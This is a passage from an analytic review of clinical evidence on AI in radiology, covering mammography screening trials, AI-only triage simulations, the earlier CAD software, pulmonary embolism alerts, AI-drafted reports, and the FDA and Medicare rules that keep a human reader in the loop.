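The adjustment raises the increase in cancers found from 8 percent to 17.6 percent and turns a 16 percent rise in recalls into a slight fall. The correction is reasonable, since the bias is real and the result hardly changed when the team varied its methods. Still, the headline results depend as much on a statistical model as on the recorded numbers of cancers and recalls. The adjustment also accounts only for whether the AI tagged an examination as normal, so it can't fully correct for a radiologist who switched viewers because a particular image looked difficult.

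More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers alone (5.2 against 4.8 per 1,000) could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but did not improve for in-situ ones. The two studies' results are therefore closer on the size of the increase than on the types of cancer that made it up.

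The safety-net alerts are PRAIM's most direct evidence about radiologists and AI correcting each other. They appeared 2,233 times, always after a radiologist had called the examination normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts flagged cancers, but plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

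### Denmark, South Korea, the United States and England

The breast screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, ran simulations before it introduced AI. Slides by the programme's head, Vejborg (2026), *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, describe the simulations, which were based on 114,421 women's examinations and were carried out with a founder of the company behind the software. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compares women who attended before and after the programme introduced AI.

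According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the cancer detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, the false-positive rate fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and the reading workload fell by a third. These results are better than MASAI's because false positives also fell, but other things may have changed between the two periods. As in Sweden, at least one radiologist reads every examination.

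South Korea uses a single reader, so its AI-STREAM study could compare a radiologist working alone with one who has AI. With AI, cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, with no significant change in recalls. This supports the view that AI helps radiologists, but it can't settle the joint-accuracy claim without a figure for the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled AI-STREAM with the two Swedish trials but advised readers not to use the result, because the three studies addressed different questions. AI-STREAM's researchers call the analysis preliminary, and *The AI-STREAM Study* says final results will come after 2026.

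Results from the United States suggest that the benefit of AI depends on who reads the mammograms. In a study that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported in July, the recall rate rose from 9.06 to 10.4 percent when radiologists used AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38 to 3.89 percent. These figures imply that detection rose from about 3.1 to 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Most of the gain was among general radiologists, while breast specialists showed no significant change. However, the European programmes also improved, and they mostly employ specialists, so expertise can't fully explain the difference.

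Two randomised trials should provide more evidence. The American one, PRISM, will cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms in five states, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint's AI software to be tested in $16M trial*. Its researchers will also survey radiologists about whether they rely on the AI too much or too little (UCLA Health, 2026).

EDITH, the English trial and the largest so far, started on 23 November 2026 and will take about three years to enrol its participants, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It is due to include 660,000 women at 30 centres. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* page describes three groups: ordinary double reading, AI that looks for missed cancers after a human has read the images, and AI that first sorts women into high and low risk. The researchers will follow the women for four more years.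 A human will read every image in all three groups, so the trial will not test AI alone.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Mitchell Katz's proposal that radiologists check only the mammograms AI flags goes further than any of these trials. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from simulations, in which researchers take examinations that radiologists have already read and work out what would have happened if the radiologists had skipped some.

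In PRAIM, the largest of these studies, the AI tagged 262,055 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them all and found cancer in 45. If the AI's tag had been final, the programme would have missed those 45 of 2,881 cancers, or 1.6 percent. Under the study's model, the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6 percent higher, and its recall rate would have been 15 percent lower, instead of 2.5 percent lower.

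Those 45 cancers give the clearest measure so far of both the benefit and the burden of having radiologists check mammograms that AI has tagged as normal. Two radiologists read each examination, spending an average of 39 seconds on those tagged as normal. That time was measured only in the AI viewer, but if it holds for all examinations tagged as normal, radiologists spent about 126 hours reading them for each cancer found. For the remaining examinations, the same calculation gives less than three hours per cancer. Radiologists also recalled 3,067 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 67 without cancer for each one with it.

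Radiologists who used the AI viewer also found fewer of these cancers. They found 20 among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal (about 1.3 per 10,000), while the control group's radiologists found 25 among 107,164 (about 2.3 per 10,000). A lower rate would be expected if the tag made radiologists less careful, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that normal tags may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. The difference could have other causes, because there were so few cancers and radiologists chose their own viewer.

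Simulations have two weaknesses, which bias their results in opposite directions. They don't count a cancer as missed if both the AI and the radiologists missed it, though it may appear later as an interval cancer. They also don't capture how radiologists might do better if they saw only the harder cases. In PRAIM, removing the examinations tagged as normal would have raised the cancer rate among the remaining women from 6 to 14 per 1,000, which should make each cancer harder to overlook.

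A Norwegian study applied AI to 30,724 past examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that sending only the higher-risk examinations to radiologists could have cut their reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. In an American simulation by WashU Medicine and the company Whiterabbit.ai, removing the very low-risk mammograms would have reduced recalls without missing any detected cancers.

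Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain. The study compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which AI alone cleared low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the others with its help.

| Study | Type | Work saved | Effect on cancers found |
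|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Simulated from a working programme | 57% | 45 of 2,881 lost |
| Norway | Retrospective | About 70% | 2.7% lost |
| Córdoba, Spain | Prospective | 63.6% | Net gain, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 |

The Spanish result is the most favourable and the hardest to interpret. A net gain of one cancer per 1,000 is possible even if the AI wrongly cleared several, as long as the AI-assisted radiologists found enough extra cancers in other women to outnumber them. Recalls also rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, or seven more women recalled for each extra cancer found. All of the gain came from ordinary mammograms, since detection with tomosynthesis stayed about the same.

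For low-risk mammograms in organised screening, these studies don't support Mohammed Suhail's warning that any use of AI-only reads would immediately cause deaths. They show that AI alone would miss some cancers that radiologists now catch, about one for every 5,800 women cleared in PRAIM. Screening programmes have to decide whether the hours radiologists spend finding that one cancer would prevent more harm if spent on other patients.

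### Wrong three times in 10,000

David Lubarsky claimed that his network's AI is wrong in only about 3 of every 10,000 negative results. The figure can't be traced beyond his remark, because Radiology Business' account of the panel mentions no study, product or length of follow-up.

The statistic is the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. It is bound to be high in screening because few women have cancer. If 6 women in 1,000 have it, a program that cleared everybody without examining their mammograms would be right 99.4 percent of the time. Judging the software by its three misses in 10,000 therefore requires knowing how many cancers there were to find.

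| Women with cancer, per 10,000 | Correct if the program clears everyone | Share of cancers found if it misses three |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |

In the MASAI trial, negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, barely differed between the two groups, even though sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent with double reading. Counting interval cancers, negative predictive value was about 99.84 percent with AI support and 99.82 percent with double reading. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported values of 99.8 to 99.9 percent for both AI and radiologists in an American study, although at one threshold the AI would have recalled 14 percent of women with ordinary mammograms, compared with the 7.2 percent recalled by radiologists.

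Lubarsky's figure is still better than MASAI's, which works out at 16 to 18 misses in 10,000. But MASAI's Swedish researchers waited two years for missed cancers to appear. PRAIM counted only those that radiologists found at the same screening, and by that standard its AI was wrong less than twice in 10,000. A fair comparison would need the radiologists' error rate, the same follow-up period for both, and the number of healthy women each would recall.

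### Scans with many possible findings

These results carry over poorly to most of radiology. A screening mammogram is checked only for signs of breast cancer, but the chest CT of a man with a cough has to be checked for tumours, pneumonia, clots, fractures and dozens of other things. Suppose there are 50 of them and a hospital wants an AI's all-clear to be as safe as in PRAIM, with one detectable miss in 5,800 cleared scans. The AI could then miss each finding, on average, only once in 290,000 cleared scans. Researchers would have to follow up almost three million patients to observe even ten misses of one finding, and few diseases have a registry, as cancer does, that would record the misses.

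Software would also be able to clear a smaller share of scans outside screening. In PRAIM, the software classified more than half of the mammograms as safely normal, but CT scans of patients who are already ill usually show something to report. The 44 percent reduction in reading workload in MASAI came from removing a second reader, and most other scans and most American mammograms have only one.

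Screening also requires less contextual judgment from a radiologist. The women have no symptoms, no referring doctor has asked a question, and the only decision is whether to do more tests. Earlier mammograms, which radiologists routinely compare with new ones, made no significant difference to the AI's accuracy in the Norwegian study. Lung cancer screening is the nearest equivalent elsewhere in radiology, since it also looks for one disease in people without symptoms. But a chest CT also shows the heart, the spine and part of the liver, and someone has to decide what to do about any unexpected findings there.

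## What hospital records show about AI in daily use

American radiologists have already adopted one generation of software for reading mammograms, called computer-aided detection (CAD), and Medicare paid extra for its use. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising early tests, but researchers who later examined clinics' records found that it had not made radiologists more accurate.

### The first generation of mammography software

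In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues report that radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5 percent of American screening mammograms in 2001. After Medicare's extra payments made CAD common, it cost more than $400 million a year.

The early tests measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes an observational study of community clinics between 1998 and 2002, in which radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD than without it. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD during the study, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by a fifth, but radiologists found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms.

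Lehman and colleagues studied only digital mammograms, 625,625 of them from 2003 to 2009, and found no benefit from CAD even when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. This design addressed the possible objection that radiologists in earlier research were still learning to use CAD, often on film.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
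| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The last row suggests that CAD made some radiologists worse. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the row covers only a subgroup. At the study's average cancer rate, those radiologists' unaided readings would have included only about 230 cancers. But the result fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which radiologists were less likely to act on visible cancers that CAD had left unmarked. The Nottingham readers made the same kind of mistake with modern AI.

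CAD also produced many false marks. According to Lehman and colleagues, it would at best help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to do so. In the German PRAIM study, about one in 11 of the safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The comparison is rough because a second German radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway, but radiologists still have much more reason to take a second look when one alert in 11 is a cancer than when one in thousands is.

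This is the main reason to expect more from current software than from CAD. But CAD also did well in tests before it failed in clinics, so good test results for a newer tool don't show that it will help in daily use.

### Five years of alerts about blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows one modern tool through five years of daily use at a large academic hospital system. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung and kills more than 30 percent of patients who go untreated. The study covers 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024, which doctors ordered because they suspected a clot, and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports. Eight sites introduced the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

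When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, with a heatmap over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. The alerts rarely changed the order in which radiologists worked, because for the typical radiologist, 99.7 percent of them arrived after she had opened the scan. The AI therefore served as a second opinion rather than as triage.

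The researchers had AI results for 53,880 scans. Per 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the AI reached these conclusions:

| | Radiologist diagnoses a clot | Radiologist finds no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI flags nothing | 16 | 878 |

The average radiologist agreed with the AI 84 percent of the time when it flagged a clot and 97 percent of the time when it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

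But a gap like this would appear even if radiologists ignored the AI. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a clot, and a radiologist and an AI each have 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity. They read the scans separately, and their errors are unrelated. The radiologist would then agree with 75 percent of the AI's flags and 97 percent of its negatives, because most patients have no clot and both readers usually read those scans correctly. The agreement rates are therefore weak evidence of how much radiologists trust the software.

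### Why radiologists stopped rejecting flags

Radiologists rejected almost 30 percent of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12 percent by the second. The rate then roughly levelled off.

Radiologists may have come to reject fewer flags because they learned that the flags were usually right, or because they stopped checking them properly, which would be automation bias. The hospital's records of agreement would look the same in both cases. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans a year for blood clots, and radiologists reject 30 of the flags at first and 12 later. If 88 flags are correct, radiologists could have dismissed 18 real clots at first and later rejected only the 12 false alarms. If only 70 are correct, they could have rejected exactly the 30 false alarms at first and later accepted 18 of them, so that 18 patients took blood thinners they didn't need.

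Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both explanations and add a third, that hospitals may encourage radiologists to follow the AI because a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit. The mix of hospitals also changed, because they count years from the first introduction in 2019 and other sites joined later.

Diagnosis rates are another reason to think that some of the fall may reflect different flags or different hospitals, not only a change in radiologists' behaviour. The AI flagged about 11 percent of scans. If radiologists had just begun accepting more flags of the same quality, the share of patients diagnosed with a clot should have risen by almost 2 percentage points. The researchers saw no such rise, although the monthly rate varied between 7 and 14 percent, which could hide a small one.

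Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20 percent of flags to rejecting none. The radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65 percent in the first year, 30 percent by year two and 50 percent by year five. The median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and would have received about seven flags a year, so even a 50 percent rejection rate could mean only three or four rejected flags a year.

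Years of experience made no clear difference to how often radiologists rejected the AI's flags. Women rejected 12 percent of flags and men 18 percent. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the AI's highlighted images agreed with 91 percent of its flags. Agreement was about 81 percent among those who did this much less or much more often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who did it less bypassed the AI, while those who did it more examined its evidence closely enough to find faults. That is plausible, but the data can't show which group was right.

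### Who was right when they disagreed?

To find out how disagreements between radiologists and the AI were resolved, the researchers looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8 percent) did. Based on the published percentages, about 48 of them had first received a clot diagnosis that the AI did not support, and about 26 had an AI flag that the radiologist had rejected.

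| First scan | Patients scanned again | Later, both find a clot | Later, both find none | Later, only the radiologist finds a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | about 48 | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Only the AI found a clot | about 26 | 31% | 65% | 4% |

The 54 percent is weak evidence that radiologists were often wrong to overrule the AI, because a later scan can show no clot even when the first diagnosis was correct. These patients had probably received treatment, and a clot can dissolve within 30 days. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again only 36 percent of the time.

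The rejected flags are just as hard to judge. In about eight of the 26 patients, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on a later scan, which the radiologist may have missed the first time or which may have formed since. Doctors were also about twice as likely to order another scan after a disagreement, so the patients who came back were unusual. The radiologist who read the second scan could see the AI's answer too, so the second reading wasn't an independent check.

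Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, has better evidence on whether the AI or the radiologists were right when they disagreed. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that radiologists and a tool made by Aidoc agreed on 97.8 percent of 32,501 scans there. AuntMinnie's earlier conference report on the Northwell work, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, adds that the AI was right in 23 percent of the disagreements. The radiologists had seen the AI's output before they decided.

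Together, these figures imply about 22 disagreements per 1,000 scans, with the AI right in five and the radiologist right in 17. Letting the radiologist decide would have removed 17 of the AI's errors and added five new ones. This is some of the clearest evidence from ordinary practice for the oversight claim. Errors are much rarer in ordinary practice than in the planted-error experiments.

This result also comes from software from 2021 to 2023. If a newer version made only four of those 17 errors, and radiologists still wrongly overruled it five times, overruling it would do slightly more harm than good. When a radiologist accepted a mistake by the AI, the records counted it as agreement, so Northwell's figures don't show how many of the AI's errors radiologists missed.

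### Aneurysms that only one of them found

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes another Northwell study, in which radiologists read 3,856 scans of the brain's arteries without seeing the results of Aidoc's aneurysm software. The software found 84.6 percent of the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8 percent, but the radiologists were right more often when they reported one (92.7 percent of the time, against 78.2 percent for the software).

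These percentages make it possible to estimate the numbers behind them.

| | Real aneurysm cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | about 111 | – |
| Found only by the AI | 55 | about 46 |
| Found only by radiologists | about 30 | about 11 |

The radiologists and the AI missed different aneurysms, so together they could find more than either could alone, as the joint-accuracy claim requires. But the study did not test whether they would. Radiologists who saw the AI's extra flags would have had to accept the 55 real aneurysms and reject the 46 false alarms, and the chest X-ray experiments showed that people often make such choices badly. The sensitivities also appear to leave out aneurysms that both missed, which would make them too high.

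The study also confirms that agreement rates alone don't show whether radiologists defer to AI. These radiologists could not have deferred to the AI, yet by the same estimate they agreed with 99 percent of its negative results and only about half of its flags.

### Did each radiologist really do twice the work?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the number of clot scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4 after the AI arrived, while time to diagnosis and patient mortality stayed about the same. They suggest that the AI improved workflow without harming patients. The data are consistent with this but provide little support for it, and the researchers leave the AI's causal effects to future work.

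Ten scans a month is about a fifth of one day's work for a radiologist at Davenport's sites. The increase covers only one kind of scan, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists read more in total. Hospitals may have given these scans to fewer people. The share of these scans that came from emergency departments rose from 56 to 75 percent, which would fit a shift toward radiologists who specialise in emergencies.

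The reported 16 percent growth in scans is misleading too, because it compares totals from two periods of different lengths. Monthly volume grew from 300 to 900 between 2013 and 2020, then reached 1,200 to 1,600 between late 2020 and 2022. Individual radiologists could easily have read more clot scans because of that growth, without help from AI.

The time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis averaged 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours after. Most of that time must be waiting, since a typical radiologist took about 15 minutes to get from a draft to a signed report. Even if the AI had halved those 15 minutes, the average would have fallen by only seven or eight minutes out of more than 200.

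On mortality, the abstract's "no change" fits only the longest follow-up.

| Deaths per 1,000 patients | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 43 | 51 |
| Within 90 days | 71 | 77 |
| Within one year | 117 | 118 |

The rises at 30 and 90 days are too large to be due to chance. They don't show that the AI harmed anyone, because more patients came through emergency departments in the later period and the pandemic began soon after the first sites introduced the software. For the same reasons, the steady one-year figure doesn't show that the AI was safe.

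### Reports that start from an AI draft

Drafting software could save more time than detection software because radiologists write a report on every scan, including normal ones. In Huang and colleagues' Northwestern study, the average time per X-ray report fell from 189 seconds to 160 when radiologists started from an AI draft. Given the margin of error, the saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no clear change over the same period, which makes it less likely that something else caused the improvement.

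Radiologists' edits typically amounted to 31 percent of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63 percent for other X-rays, but both kinds of draft saved time. Radiologists later had to add a correction or other note to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts, compared with 16 of the same number written before the drafts were introduced.

Twelve radiologists read the chest X-rays and 15 read the others, and they chose when to use a draft. They may have used it more often for simple cases, which would exaggerate the saving. The researchers did not assign cases at random, and they call for further experiments.

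The same software could also warn of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. During a test in which clinicians could not see its alerts, it flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and 56 of those patients had one. It caught 24 of the 33 unexpected cases that needed urgent attention and missed the other nine. Its flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the doctors in charge. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert could have prevented that discharge.

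A newer drafting tool, Aidoc's First Read, covers CT scans as well as chest X-rays and is still investigational. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results that Aidoc released on 30 November. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started from an AI draft. They found discrepancies in 2.4 percent of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4 percent of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3 and 4.8 percent.

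The company's evidence suggests 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports. If independent researchers confirm this, it would be a better result than Northwestern's, where accuracy did not change. But comparing radiologists with and without the tool can't show whether they improved on its drafts.

AI may also improve the quality of less experienced radiologists' reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists read each patient's chest X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports that started from a draft averaged 4.36 for quality, and the others averaged 4.12. A senior radiologist reviewed and finalised every report, so patients did not depend on the juniors to notice the AI's mistakes.

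### Minutes saved and minutes added

In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz said that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down" because radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real. He was more positive about drafting tools. In the same article, the company Rad AI claims that its software saves radiologists about an hour in a nine-hour shift by writing a report's concluding impression from their dictated findings.

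Detection tools can sometimes speed up reporting. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam examined 39,323 chest CT scans. The median reporting time fell from 21.3 minutes to 18.2 after software that finds and measures lung nodules was introduced. Measuring nodules by hand is slow, so a tool that does it could well save more time than it takes to use.

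Chest specialists gained nearly all the benefit. Their reading times fell 25 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for general radiologists. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the software and its fit with their routine may explain the gap, but some other change in the specialists' work could also explain it. The largest saving, almost 12 minutes, was on scans timed to the heartbeat, which is surprising for a tool that looks for lung nodules. The researchers estimated times from computer logs, which can't distinguish reading from interruptions, and they did not measure accuracy.

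Saving time on one kind of scan frees little of a radiologist's day. If chest CT takes up a tenth of her reading time, cutting the time she spends on it by 15 percent frees only 1.5 percent of the total. This helps explain how individual studies can find faster reporting while radiologists at Davenport's sites still read about 49 examinations a day. Drafting tools could have a larger effect because they can cover many more kinds of scan.

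### How widely radiologists use AI

Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI, but this counts anyone who used it at all. Company figures are even less precise. In announcing results from its use of Aidoc's software, the American hospital network Mercy (2026) says that nearly 2,000 hospitals now have the software and that it has analysed more than 150 million patient cases. The hospital count can include a hospital that uses one program for one disease.

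Radiologists may make little use of AI even after their hospital adopts it. Drafts contributed to only 4 percent of the 299,164 X-rays from which the Northwestern team drew its data, partly because the hospital had given only some radiologists access and the team left out readings that involved trainees. At the hospitals in the clot study, the AI analysed 86 percent of eligible scans, but the typical radiologist moved the cursor over the highlighted image for only about a third of notifications. By contrast, radiologists in the clinics Lehman and colleagues studied were using CAD on 83 percent of screening mammograms by 2012. That older software didn't work, but it was more widely used in its own field than AI now appears to be across radiology.

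Use also depends on the task. The tools in these hospital studies mostly look for one urgent or easily missed finding, such as a clot, an aneurysm or a nodule, and software that drafts whole reports is only starting to spread. Mercy describes a case in which Aidoc's software flagged a small lung clot on a scan ordered for an unrelated reason, and a follow-up scan confirmed it. A single success in a hospital announcement is weak evidence, but AI could plausibly add more by finding unsuspected clots than it did in the clot study, which included only patients whose doctors already suspected one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that 15 to 30 percent of pulmonary embolism diagnoses are incidental, found on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons.

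### Have hospitals cut radiologists' hours?

None of these studies reports that a hospital cut radiologists' jobs or total hours after adopting AI. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) mentions new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient, but radiologists can read each scan more efficiently without a reduction in staff.

Huang and colleagues estimate that AI-drafted reports reduced the work in their study from 79 radiologist shifts to 67. They calculated this from the time saved per report, not from hospital records of cancelled shifts, and assumed that each shift was eight hours of uninterrupted X-ray reporting. The paper also puts the saving at a little over 63 hours, which does not match the 96 hours in 12 eight-hour shifts.

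In the clot study, 309 radiologists signed reports before the AI and 187 afterwards. The drop does not necessarily mean that staff were cut, because the earlier period was longer, giving more people time to join and leave, and the count includes anyone who signed a report on even one of these scans.

A hospital that needed fewer radiologists because of AI could stop advertising a post, buy fewer readings from outside companies or not replace a radiologist who retires. With so many vacancies, it would probably take steps like these before laying anyone off. Headcounts would not show all of these changes, so researchers would also need records of radiologists' total hours and of outsourced readings.

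## Laws, payment and liability that require a human reader

A doctor still signs almost every radiology report in American hospitals. This could be because software isn't good enough to work alone, or because the rules don't allow it to. The FDA decides which uses a manufacturer may market its software for, a federal law restricts who may interpret mammograms, Medicare sets conditions for payment, and each state decides who may practise medicine.

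### What the FDA has cleared

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them (77 percent) in radiology. The agency's list had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and radiology accounted for three-quarters of the decisions in the first half of that year.

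These figures overstate how many programs read scans. A new version of an old product can count as a separate entry, and 465 of the radiology entries were general software for processing or managing images. Clearance is also weak evidence that a product helps patients. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices in which only 1.6 percent had data from a randomised trial.

About 96 percent of the devices came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, which in radiology nearly always includes a human reader. The eCFR rule for cancer-diagnosis software describes the product as "intended to aid" in judging a suspicious spot. The FDA's *Product Classification* database describes triage software as prioritising images for review by clinical users specified in advance.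 A company that bases its product on one of these must therefore include the human reader in its own product's intended use.

A program that issued final reports would have a different intended use, and would probably need either the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device, or full premarket approval. In 2018 the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. So the agency has no general objection to autonomous diagnosis, but a company would have to prove its case for radiology without an equivalent product to cite.

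### Would radiologists notice faulty software?

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let companies launch new detection, diagnosis or triage products without a new review if they already had one such product cleared and met conditions such as training users and monitoring results. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Its reasons included varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

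The petition relied partly on a version of the oversight claim, that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes in the software by examining the images, or that routine testing would reveal them. Carey reports that the FDA disagreed, replying that nobody may know whether the software was right about a patient until after a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

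Arithmetic supports the FDA. Suppose an update raises the share of cancers that a mammography program misses from 10 to 12 percent. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, the program would miss one more cancer in about every 8,300 mammograms. A radiologist who reads 49 a day would take about 170 days to read that many, and could correct many of the program's individual errors without noticing that it had become worse.

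The American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA in February that users of exempted software should be able to interpret images without it. The College suggested that if the FDA insisted on this, the agency could judge the software on its standalone performance and stop requiring proof that readers improve with it. Harrison.ai later backed a similar change in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, reasoning that clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". But in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, good standalone performance didn't lead to better readings. Dropping the reader studies would leave a human in the process but remove the main pre-sale test of what that person does with the software.

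Harrison.ai has a stronger argument about scope. Its American clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and head CTs, while doctors in other countries can use systems that check for more than 100 findings. The FDA disclosed that, over several years, it had put every application in one product category on hold for reasons that included poor testing or poor results. Harrison.ai infers from this that the standard suits the technology poorly, while the FDA cites it as a reason to keep reviewing each product. The company's warning that the US could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 is hard to believe, since fewer than 40,000 are practising now.

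### What a "breakthrough" designation allows

Three companies received breakthrough designations in 2026 for software that drafts radiology reports: Cognita in March, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, explains that the designation brings more regular contact with the FDA, priority review and, where appropriate, more flexible trial designs. The designation doesn't permit a company to sell the product.

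Hospitals can already use such tools in research studies that an ethics board has approved, and Palmer reports that some practices were doing so by June. A hospital may therefore be drafting real patients' reports with AI software that the FDA has not cleared. The designation can also cover less than the product does. Aidoc's covers four life-threatening findings, while Reuter describes a tool meant to draft text on more than 100.

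In all three products, a radiologist approves the final report. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that radiologists would check and edit reports instead of dictating them. Aidoc acknowledges that such software carries a risk of automation bias, according to Hall (2026), in *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*.

These tools will be difficult to test because a draft can mention thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier scans. Blankemeier said that testing every one would be "infeasible". The FDA will have to decide how much it can infer from a sample and how much to rely on the radiologist to catch any remaining errors. It rejected that kind of reliance in April.

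Late 2026 brought no change in the radiologist's legal role. Aidoc's and Harrison.ai's drafting tools were still investigational at the end of November.

### Mammograms, Medicare fees and medical licences

The FDA regulates what companies sell and generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states. Other rules apply directly to the person who reads the scan.

| US rule | What it requires | Who can meet it |
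|---|---|---|
| Mammography Quality Standards Act, 1992 | A qualified interpreting physician reads every mammogram | A licensed physician with training in mammography who reads at least 960 every two years |
| Medicare's rule on physicians' fees | A physician personally provides the interpretation | Any suitably qualified physician |
| Medicare's conditions for hospitals | Whoever interprets the image signs the report | A radiologist or another practitioner |
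| State licensing laws | A licensed person makes the diagnosis | Physicians, and some others within limits |

The federal mammography law is the strictest. Mitchell Katz, who wants AI to do first reads in breast screening, asked other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't push to change New York's regulations, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. New York reserves diagnosis for licensed professionals, but even if the state changed its rules, federal law would still require a physician to interpret the mammograms that the AI had cleared.

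For most other scans, the law requires a physician but not necessarily a radiologist. Medicare lets a hospital's medical staff decide which images need a radiologist's specialised knowledge, and emergency doctors and cardiologists interpret many images themselves. These rules protect radiologists from competition by software much more than from competition by other doctors.

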